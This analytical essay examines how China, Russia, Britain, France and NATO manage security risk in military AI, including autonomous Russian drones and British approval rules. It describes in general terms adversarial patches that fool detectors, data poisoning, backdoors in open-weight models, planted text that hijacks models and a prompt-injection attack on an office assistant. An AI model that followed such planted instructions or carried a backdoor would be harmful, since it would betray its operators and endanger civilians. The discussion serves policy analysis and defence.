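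Supporters of wide use responded by proposing federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. Federated verification, in which several parties check the model, could catch a tampered copy. Watermarks could help trace a leak, and authentication makes it harder for outsiders to log in. None of these measures stops a model from following instructions in an enemy document, or from assigning targets too aggressively even without enemy interference.

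### Chinese chips and open models

A foreign government could tamper with a chip or model, or cut off the supply. This gives the PLA a reason to prefer Chinese technology, and the Pentagon the same reason to ban it. Many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick studied require domestic technology. Cheung and Lau note that Chinese writers present DeepSeek's success as a political achievement in "algorithmic sovereignty". They also note that DeepSeek's models can run on Huawei's chips.

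In November 2026, a US congressional commission reported that Chinese processors still lagged behind American ones and that China's military was seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Procurement records show that a university with deep ties to the PLA bought Nvidia's H200 chips as recently as October (AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, 2026).

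Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, since export controls limit what Nvidia can sell in China. The tenders suggest that some PLA units consider the risk worth taking, at least for research. A tampered chip in a laboratory would do less immediate harm than one in a missile. The tenders do not show how many American chips the PLA uses or where.

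Military researchers have accepted a similar risk with American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that the researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Training on a foreign company's answers gives that company some influence over the resulting model. If the company recognised such a customer, it could, in principle, poison the data with subtly wrong answers.

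Another difference is that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), while the weights of most models the Pentagon uses are not public. A PLA unit can therefore run a Chinese model on its own machines, inspect it and keep using it even if the company objects, which avoids a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

American analysts can download the same weights the PLA starts from. With this white-box access, they can search in private for planted text that hijacks the model. The PLA may fine-tune its copy on secret data, which could make some of those attacks fail, but others would probably still work. An enemy of the United States who wants the same access to ChatGPT or Gemini has to steal the weights.

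### Attacking an opponent's AI

Few public sources describe how China would attack an enemy's algorithms and data in a war, but it appears to be preparing to do so. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science designed the printed board that hides cars from a drone's ordinary and infrared cameras. PLA units have asked for AI tools to interfere with satellite signals and for a range to practise AI-assisted network attacks. The doctrine of system destruction also suggests such preparation, because the sensors and command systems that the PLA would try to hit increasingly use AI.

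Chinese authors often reason from an opponent's weaknesses to China's. Some cite a 2011 cyberattack at a US air base that operated Predator and Reaper drones as proof that even the most advanced armed forces are vulnerable. Others say China's hypersonic missiles confuse American radars and infrared sensors, and fear that an enemy could deceive Chinese sensors too.

PLA planners probably expect attacks on their AI, but they may not defend against them. The researchers who print patterns to fool detectors may never speak to the officials who buy detectors, and the PLA's trouble sharing data between services suggests that such gaps in communication are common.

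### What outsiders can see in service

At its September 2025 military parade, China displayed equipment including uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, has unveiled a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek. Images in state media also show armed robot dogs in military drills, as Taipei Times (2025) reports.

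Displaying a vehicle in a parade does not show whether its software can distinguish a real tank from a painted plywood decoy. According to TechCentral, which carried the same Reuters investigation, the extent of deployment is a state secret. Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built or whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that scout in packs. The House committees reported about a year later and had newer tenders to examine, but they still identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

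### Official positions

China's diplomats take the same cautious line as the PLA Daily. In a position paper for a UN weapons conference in December 2021, China urged countries to use military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and avoid immature technologies that could have serious consequences. The government's arms-control white paper of November 2025 also calls for prudence and human control, although China has declined to endorse some international declarations on military AI. Lim found that the official line on human command did not change in PLA Daily articles up to June 2026. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes an article from New Year's Eve 2024, which says that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment".

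These statements do little to define how secure a system has to be. A commander could satisfy a general demand for human control by approving targets from a list that an enemy has corrupted. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons at least requires tests against adversaries who adapt, and names the officials who must approve a weapon. China may have equivalent rules that it keeps secret.

### Caution or speed

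On one reading, the PLA is more cautious than the Pentagon. Chinese officials have not publicly argued, as Hegseth did, that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment. The PLA also has less to gain from haste now, because it is not fighting a war and loses no troops by waiting six more months for a safer drone.

On another reading, Chinese officers write cautiously about military AI but buy it quickly. The tenders are better evidence of priorities than the articles about human command, because a tender with a three-month deadline commits money and staff. They show a force that experiments quickly and widely, but they are weak evidence of how much risk it accepts in the field, and neither reading has much support on that question. The comparison with the Pentagon is also uneven, because American officials publicize how many people use their tools, whereas outsiders might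 not find out for years if the PLA gave a million staff an insecure chatbot.

Several kinds of evidence could help settle the question. Researchers who hold the tenders could count how many require a test before the PLA accepts the product, and how many of those tests include deliberate attacks. They could also measure how long units wait between buying a prototype and ordering it in bulk. A year of trials would suggest caution, while an order within weeks would suggest the PLA accepts a good deal of risk. It would also help to have detailed accounts of exercises in which an opposing force is allowed to deceive the AI, especially if they include failures.

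The most direct evidence may come from weapons that China sells abroad. A buyer's engineers, or an enemy who recovers a crashed drone, could test whether it accepts an unsigned update or attacks a plywood decoy tank. The results might not apply to China's own drones, because it may keep better-protected versions for itself.

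## How much risk Russia accepts

Ukrainian engineers regularly open up crashed Russian drones, so outsiders know much more about Russia's military AI than about China's. The wreckage suggests that Russia's military sends experimental software into combat on cheap drones and tolerates frequent failures, errors that kill civilians and the loss of intact drones to the enemy. Outsiders know much less about the software in Russian headquarters, where mistakes would do Russia more harm.

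### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian attack drone, a Molniya, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and drone experts cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) say that its operators sent it towards the petrol station and left it to choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to fly around a building and hit a wall first, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The fatal error therefore seems to have been in steering, which an accuracy test of the recognition model would not have revealed.

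Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, lists the evidence that nobody was flying the drone. It was one of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, civilian minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. This evidence shows that no pilot was steering by radio, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no antenna either. The claim that the drone chose its own target depends on its code, which Ukrainian specialists say listed the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia identified the modules, but the published report did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

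The specialists could read the code and the stored terrain images because the module was not encrypted. Some of the other drones failed to explode and came down largely intact. Ukraine can therefore test decoys against a working copy of the model as it designs them. Ukrainian developers encrypt their own drones' software to make it harder to study. The Russian developers either did not expect Ukraine to recover the drone intact or were not very concerned about it.

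### What the wreckage shows

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, CSIS, 2026) is the fullest study of these weapons. It draws on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) collects later finds. One is a new cruise missile, and Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the Nvidia module inside it "may indicate" the use of AI.

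| Weapon | What its AI apparently does | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Recognises targets and refines the final approach | The manufacturer and one operator |
| Molniya, standard version | Homes in on a high-contrast object that an operator has chosen | Russian reports, summarised by Bondar |
| Molniya, 2026 test version | Chooses an object near a set destination | Ukrainian examination of wreckage |
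| V2U | Searches for targets and chooses among them | Ukrainian intelligence; Bondar thinks it likely |
| Shahed-136 with a camera | Compares what it films with stored models of targets | Nvidia module recovered in June 2025 |
| S-71M cruise missile | Unknown | Nvidia module reported in August 2026 |

The V2U, a drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres, has changed the most. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, but those from October and November had no means of communication. According to Bondar, the software reportedly uses YOLOv5, a public object detector. Researchers have used printed patches to fool detectors from the same family.

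In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar interprets this as a decision by the group of drones, but V2Us recovered a month later still had modems, so a person may have redirected them. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but says this is an inference.

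Manufacturers' claims need the most caution. ZALA says that one of its Lancets hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator has described an AI feature, "Ira", that he can switch on for the final approach. Bondar links it to IRRA, software that ZALA sells for inspecting energy infrastructure and spotting fires. Another company, Kronshtadt, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it had fielded any.

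Nobody has published a reliable hit rate for Russian drones that choose their own targets. Reports for September 2025 put launches at about 2,200 for the Molniya-2 and 400 for the Lancet, but launch counts don't measure how well the drones work. Wreckage is a biased sample because a drone that hits its target usually destroys its own electronics, while one that crashes without exploding leaves them for investigators. Both sides also have a stake in what is reported, since Russian firms want orders and Ukraine wants tighter controls on the chips used in the drones.

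Bendett, who studies the Russian armed forces for the American research organisation CNA, warns in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* that it is often hard to tell whether Russia's defence ministry has used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. Recovered modules reduce that doubt, but Bondar notes that suitable hardware does not prove that a drone operated autonomously.

### Why jamming leads to autonomy

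Both sides jam the radio links that pilots use and the satellite signals that guide most long-range drones. A pilot can steer through a fibre-optic cable instead, but the cable adds weight and limits range and payload. Onboard software avoids these drawbacks and protects pilots, who have become prime targets.

Navigation is easier to automate than recognising and choosing targets. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, can now navigate by stored pictures of the ground, as Ukraine's long-range drones do. This takes only a computer the size of a credit card, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. The Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya all use the same navigation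 module, called Susanin. Recognising and choosing targets takes a stronger computer, such as the Jetson Orin.

Removing the modem leaves the enemy no link to jam or hijack, but then no operator can notice a decoy or call off the attack.

Ukraine faces the same jamming and is moving in the same direction. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially fields no such weapons. The war therefore explains much of the push towards autonomy, but not why Russia would test its drones on petrol stations in a city, as local air defence officials say it has. That choice is stronger evidence of Russia's risk tolerance than the software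 is.

### When a 50 percent hit rate is good enough

According to Bondar, a Molniya costs $300 to $5,000, depending on its equipment, and a Lancet costs about $50,000. In an example with invented hit rates, a $5,000 Molniya hits its target 50 percent of the time and a Lancet 90 percent.

- Molniya: $5,000 / 0.5 = $10,000 per hit
- Lancet: $50,000 / 0.9 ≈ $55,600 per hit

The Lancet would become the cheaper choice only if the enemy cut the Molniya's hit rate to 9 percent. A commander who needs to be more certain of a hit can send more drones. If their misses are independent, five Molniyas have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of hitting the target at least once.

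A hit rate that is acceptable for the drone would make a program that ranks targets for a whole front do more harm than good. If commanders attack the program's top 100 targets each day and half are wrong, the army attacks 50 wrong places a day. Sending five weapons to each place does not help, because all five go to the same wrong place. If the enemy caused the errors by planting false data, it may also have chosen where the weapons go.

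The argument for cheap drones has limits. If a decoy fools the model that all the drones run, sending five is no better than sending one. Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that large numbers make up for even a 25 percent error rate, which is reasonable if an error means hitting an empty field. But if an error means hitting a bus, 1,000 drones would make 250 such strikes, and sending more would increase the harm. Bondar finds that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties, which suggests that it gives this harm little weight.

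It is unclear whether Russia is stricter with software for headquarters. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russia no longer prioritizes a single command system for everything and is putting more effort into separate programs for particular tasks. Separate programs limit how far one error can spread, but CSIS attributes the change to battlefield needs, not caution.

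### Smuggled chips and borrowed models

Bondar examined 705 parts relevant to AI from a Ukrainian database of components recovered from Russian drones. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total. China matters more as a transit route, since Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of foreign components in Russian weapons pass through it. The Nvidia module in the S-71M dates from March 2025, well after the West restricted such exports.

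A military that buys parts through smugglers cannot reliably trace where they have been. An intelligence service that found the smuggling route could insert altered modules that fail on a certain date or reveal a drone's position. Russia has some protection because Nvidia sells the module to students and start-ups in many countries, so a saboteur would have to find the batch bound for a Russian factory. None of the reports on recovered modules mentions tampering, but Ukraine would be unlikely to disclose it.

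Bondar reports that Russian developers also adapt Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, foreign models whose weights are public, for government and military use. Ukraine can study the same weights for weaknesses, as American analysts can with the models the PLA uses. In November 2025 President Putin insisted that defence rely exclusively on AI developed in Russia. An adapted foreign model may formally meet that requirement but could still contain a backdoor from its original training.

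One Russian product, Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E, retrains recognition models at the user's own base and accepts only pictures from the user's own drones. This keeps out files that an enemy has planted online, but not the drones' own footage of enemy decoys. Bondar does not say whether Russian units use it. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

### Rules on paper and tests in combat

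Russia's defence ministry has had a policy on weapons with AI since 2022, which Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* describes as internal guidelines on human accountability. Russia says that it reviews the legality of new weapons under its national procedures and that existing law is sufficient. Its ten-year defence plan has a section on AI, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024), but the state armament programme, which sets the priorities for new weapons, is classified. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires tests against an enemy who adapts, but no public Russian rule appears to do so.

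New legislation is unlikely to fill this gap. The government's draft AI law, published in March 2026, would have the security services help certify "trusted" AI from September 2027. It exempts defence, so a chatbot for civil servants could face a stricter published standard than a drone that picks its own targets.

Accountability is also hard to judge in practice. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose to attack the petrol station, so an officer could in principle be held accountable for that choice. If a V2U searches an area and attacks whatever it recognises, the officer has chosen only the area and the software.

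Russia relies heavily on combat in place of formal testing. Volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garage workshops, and the state paid for mass production after the drone had proved effective at the front. Combat is in one sense a very demanding test, because Ukrainian troops jam, camouflage and shoot with more determination than any hired red team. But a drone without a modem cannot send back data on what happened to it. If it never reaches its target, its designers may not learn whether a decoy, a software fault or a machine gun was responsible, which they need to know to fix the problem.

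A reconnaissance version of the V2U lands by parachute, so Russia can recover its recordings. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance. Analysts also suspect that Russia has begun flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate such systems. If they are right, Russia is accepting more losses now to get better data, while Ukrainian civilians bear most of the risk from the systems' errors.

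## Britain, France, NATO and the international commitments

Britain gets battlefield data from Ukraine by agreement, unlike Russia, which gathers data for its autonomous drones by attacking Ukraine with them. On 24 August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a deal that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, according to *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). Britain can now train its military models on data from the front, and its rules require project teams to document where such data came from and analyse how an enemy might have tampered with it. France puts more emphasis on owning its models and computers, while NATO and the international agreements depend mostly on promises.

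### Who signs off a British system

The British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). They cover AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need, from target recognition to personnel software. A project team rates the ethical risk of each use by likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who must approve that use.

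| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency responsible, which may delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore reach a minister if its ethical risk is high enough. Ethical risk includes harm to civilians, unclear responsibility and poor security, so it is broader than the security risk an American official accepts in an authorization to operate.

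The Army, the Navy and 15 other organisations have each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who reports every year on whether the organisation follows the rules. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers do not test or certify systems. Local managers handle most risks and pass the more serious ones upward.

This process is weak because teams rate residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose the Army rates a vehicle detector's risk as severe because a false detection could lead to a strike on civilians. The team then adds a program that searches for adversarial patches and lowers the rating to moderate, so the Army can approve the detector without going to a higher authority. Adaptive attackers have defeated most published defences. If an enemy defeats this one, the risk becomes severe again, but nobody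 above the Army has accepted it. Teams could avoid this by rating the system as if its least proven safeguard had failed.

### What evidence the British rules require

JSP 936 separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. On security, they must:

- analyse reasonable threats, including misleading inputs and poisoned data
- put appropriate safeguards in place to keep the system secure throughout development and use
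- document the provenance of all training and test data
- show that the model behaves safely on inputs outside its intended conditions
- test old behaviour as well as new behaviour after retraining
- report every known remaining vulnerability to the person who owns the risk

Designing the system to give an enemy as few ways to attack it as possible is only recommended, with the word "should". However, the duty to analyse misleading inputs clearly covers patterned boards on lorries, which the US Congress left off its list of named threats.

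The rules set no pass mark and do not explicitly require red-teaming. A team might therefore satisfy the rules with a written analysis of adversarial patches and a program that searches for such patches, without flying the detector over a real one. Teams may also argue that an AI system is acceptable because it is no riskier than the people or software it replaces. That standard is sensible for accidents but can mislead when there is an enemy. A detector that normally misses as many vehicles as analysts do could pass, even if a printed board that fools no analysts makes it miss nearly all of them.

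JSP 936 exempts common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, when the material they produce carries little risk. This exemption now looks too broad. Seven months after the ministry issued this version, researchers disclosed the email attack on Copilot, which depended on which files the assistant could read, however trivial the document it was helping to write.

The ministry calls the rules in JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist when it wrote the rules. It says teams that cannot comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The more detailed second part, which includes the toolkit for rating risk, is not public. In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners. The law firm Burges Salmon reads it as a sign of how the ministry expects suppliers to prove their systems are safe. The ministry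 promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

### Whether procedure has slowed Britain down

Britain has been slow to field AI, but the rules seem to be a minor cause. In January 2025 the parliamentary Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* described a gap between "rhetoric and reality" and said the ministry still treated AI "as a novelty", as quoted by TechInformed. The committee wanted better digital infrastructure, data management and AI skills, according to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*. JSP 936 was two months old at the time, so it cannot have caused the delays the committee described, although the ethical principles behind it date from 2022.

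In October 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence called its own work on responsible AI "formative" and named a shortage of qualified people as the biggest obstacle. In June 2026 Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, criticised the ministry for failing to produce its Defence Investment Plan and warned that the delay risked "squandering the opportunities provided by advances in technology" (Saunders, 2026, *No-show defence plan is embarrassing Britain in front of allies*). The plan has since been published, and Cole and Wilkinson report that it allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

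The rules may still cause some delay, because a team that does not know how much evidence is enough may keep collecting it or wait for someone senior to decide. Cockburn and Farrow reviewed JSP 936 in 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The ministry, however, claims that clear rules speed up adoption by giving teams confidence. Figures for how long approvals take and how many systems officials have refused would help to settle the matter, but the ministry's progress report contains neither.

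The ministry's staff also cannot produce the evidence the rules require if a contract does not give the ministry access to a model's data and test results. Ministry officials complained in 2025 of inconsistent terms with suppliers, and CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have made buying faster without adapting it to AI.

### What the war in Ukraine changed

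The war has changed the tone of the policy debate in Britain. In December 2025, the Ministry of Defence's outside ethics advisers discussed how to update its policy. The *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record advice to consider risk appetite and focus on "the ethical risks of not using AI". The advisers also wanted the new policy to cover agents and cybersecurity.

Six months later the defence secretary, John Healey, and the chief of the defence staff went much further in an open letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They cited Ukraine's experience as a reason to "go faster" and said Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. The government also launched a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to work on intelligence, planning and drone swarms. The UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*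 says the unit has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls" but will still follow strict policies and assurance processes. JSP 936 therefore appears to remain in force for the taskforce. The document does not list the exemptions, so an outsider cannot tell how much checking they remove.

The letter contains one promising idea on testing. The ministry wants to work with the AI Security Institute on ways to quickly evaluate any model from any supplier. This would help most with the shortage of specialists, since one skilled team could serve all 17 organisations.

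Targeting will put the most pressure on the rules. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and POST, Parliament's science office, reported that the first parts were due in 2026. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would take 500 analyst hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, every day. A safeguard that relies on human checking, and that helped lower a system's risk rating, may not work at that rate.

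The Ukrainian data has its own risks. It shows real Russian vehicles under fire, which no exercise can supply, but it also contains Russian camouflage and decoys, and Ukrainian staff may have mislabelled some of it. Britain can check a sample of the labels, but it has less control over American models, which the ministry also wants. JSP 936 requires the responsible senior officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, but this is hard to judge when the vendor keeps the weights and training data secret.

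Cole and Wilkinson describe "kill switch" anxieties among British policymakers, who fear that Washington could cut off technology that British forces depend on. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, Tinline (2026) argues that Britain can develop its own advanced technology without giving up the alliance.

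### France and national control

France has organised its military AI around that fear of dependence. In 2024 it created AMIAD, a defence ministry agency that develops AI for all the armed forces and employs its own engineers, so that the state does not have to buy everything from companies. France has also installed a supercomputer near Paris for classified work. It has no internet connection, and French staff with security clearances maintain it. Under a framework agreement that AMIAD oversees, the French company Mistral supplies language models that run on French-controlled infrastructure.

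This gives France security benefits. No foreign vendor can switch off its models, secret training data stays in the country, and AMIAD's engineers can inspect the weights of the models they build. They can also retrain a model after an attack without asking permission.

National control has limits. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the supercomputer with the French operator Orange, so France still has to trust foreign hardware. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and Russian developers already adapt some of them. Russia can therefore search for weaknesses in models closely related to those French forces use. French detectors are also as easily fooled by a patterned board as American ones. France does not appear to have published approval rules as detailed as JSP 936, so outsiders know more about who controls its AI than about how well it has been tested.

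### NATO's principles and its purchase of Maven

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle covers most of what NATO asks for on security. Each AI application should have a well-defined use, and members should test its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life. Governability includes people being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

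In July 2024 NATO revised its AI strategy to account for generative AI and adversaries' use of AI, including for disinformation. It called for a network of test facilities across the alliance. A NATO review board has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI, which Britain supports. None of this is legally binding, and NATO does not inspect its members' systems.

NATO can move quickly when it buys for itself. In March 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for the command that runs its operations. The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history, and the command planned to start using Maven within 30 days. The US forces' long experience with the system justified some of that speed. But NATO's data, networks and staff differ from those of the US forces, and a test result can stop applying when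 any of these change. NATO has published no results on how its version performs, with or without an enemy trying to deceive it.

### Sharing models among 32 members

A common system is most useful if members can share data and models through it, but their security rules make this difficult. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data is classified at least as highly as the data, and may need a higher classification because it combines so much of it. If Britain trains a detector on secret images, it cannot give the weights even to an ally that urgently needs them if that ally's staff or networks lack the right clearance.

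Every copy is also another chance for a thief. Suppose all 32 members hold a copy of the same model, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing it. The chance that at least one copy leaks is:

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28%

If one member has poor security and a 20 percent chance of losing its copy, the total chance of a loss rises to 41 percent. Members with better security then have little reason to share their best detector, since the enemy could use a stolen copy to design adversarial patches against all of them.

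Allies can reduce the risk by keeping the model on one well-protected server and sending it pictures, but this fails when the network goes down and does not suit a drone. They can also share evidence instead of weights, such as test methods and examples of successful attacks, though one country then has to trust another's tests. RUSI recommends that allies align their targeting policies, procedures and systems. A NATO certificate could spare each member from repeating the same trials, but it would need to state which attackers the testers had imitated. Otherwise, a member facing a stronger enemy could not rely on it.

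### What the international texts ask

Governments outside the alliance have even less reason to reveal how they test their systems. They have still agreed to several texts on military AI, though the participants vary from text to text.

| Text | Security and testing | Who joined | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Rigorous testing of safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life; a way to switch it off | The United States, Britain, France and more than 50 others | China, Russia |
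| Seoul summit, 2024 | Safeguards, testing and human involvement | 61 countries, including the United States | China; Russia was not invited |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | Risk assessments, robust testing and staff training | 35 of 85 countries present, including Britain and France | The United States, China |
| UN decision in Geneva, 2026 | Nothing specific yet; experts will draft the rules | The members of a UN weapons convention, by consensus | None blocked it |

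The US-led Political Declaration is the most useful of these on testing, because it also calls for governments to monitor AI that keeps learning in service and make sure that its critical safety features have not degraded. But it does not specify what kind of attack a system should withstand, so a government could claim to have tested a drone rigorously after testing it only in good weather against vehicles that were not painted to deceive it.

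The two summits belong to a series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. China supported the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document in Seoul, and it did not fully explain why. Some observers pointed to a passage on human control over nuclear weapons as a reason, but two months later President Xi agreed with President Biden that people should control the decision to use them, so the passage can hardly be the whole reason.

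Losing the United States as a signatory in A Coruña mattered more, because it had supported both earlier summits. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting to be responsible without limiting themselves against Russia and China. The falling number of signatures fits his account, but the text was also more concrete than the earlier ones, which would have made it harder to sign in any year.

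Nobody checks compliance with any of these texts. Supporters of the Political Declaration have met to exchange experience, including in a working group on assurance, but no government has to open its tests to the others. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, has looked for ways to reconcile faster procurement with such commitments (a chapter in SIPRI (2026)). Procurement is a sensible place to start because at least one party to a contract has a reason to enforce the duties in it.

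### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, says Britain has also opposed negotiating a treaty.

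The experts can build on 11 guiding principles that members of the same convention, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed in 2019. Under one of them, governments developing such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. This principle is more specific about enemy attacks than most later texts, and all the major military powers accepted it, probably because they need only "consider" the problem.

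The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a stronger rule. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also probably not cover Maven, a staff agent or a headquarters server that marks targets for people to approve, although an enemy could cause deaths by deceiving any of them.

Commitments on military AI will be harder to verify than those on older weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical can carry different software, and an update can change either of them within hours of an inspection. No government will give its rivals the weights of a model it may use against them. Rules about hardware are easier to check. If a treaty required every attack drone to have a radio link that lets an operator call off a strike, investigators could look for the modem in the wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists already do. They could not tell from the wreckage whether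 anyone had tested the drone against a decoy.
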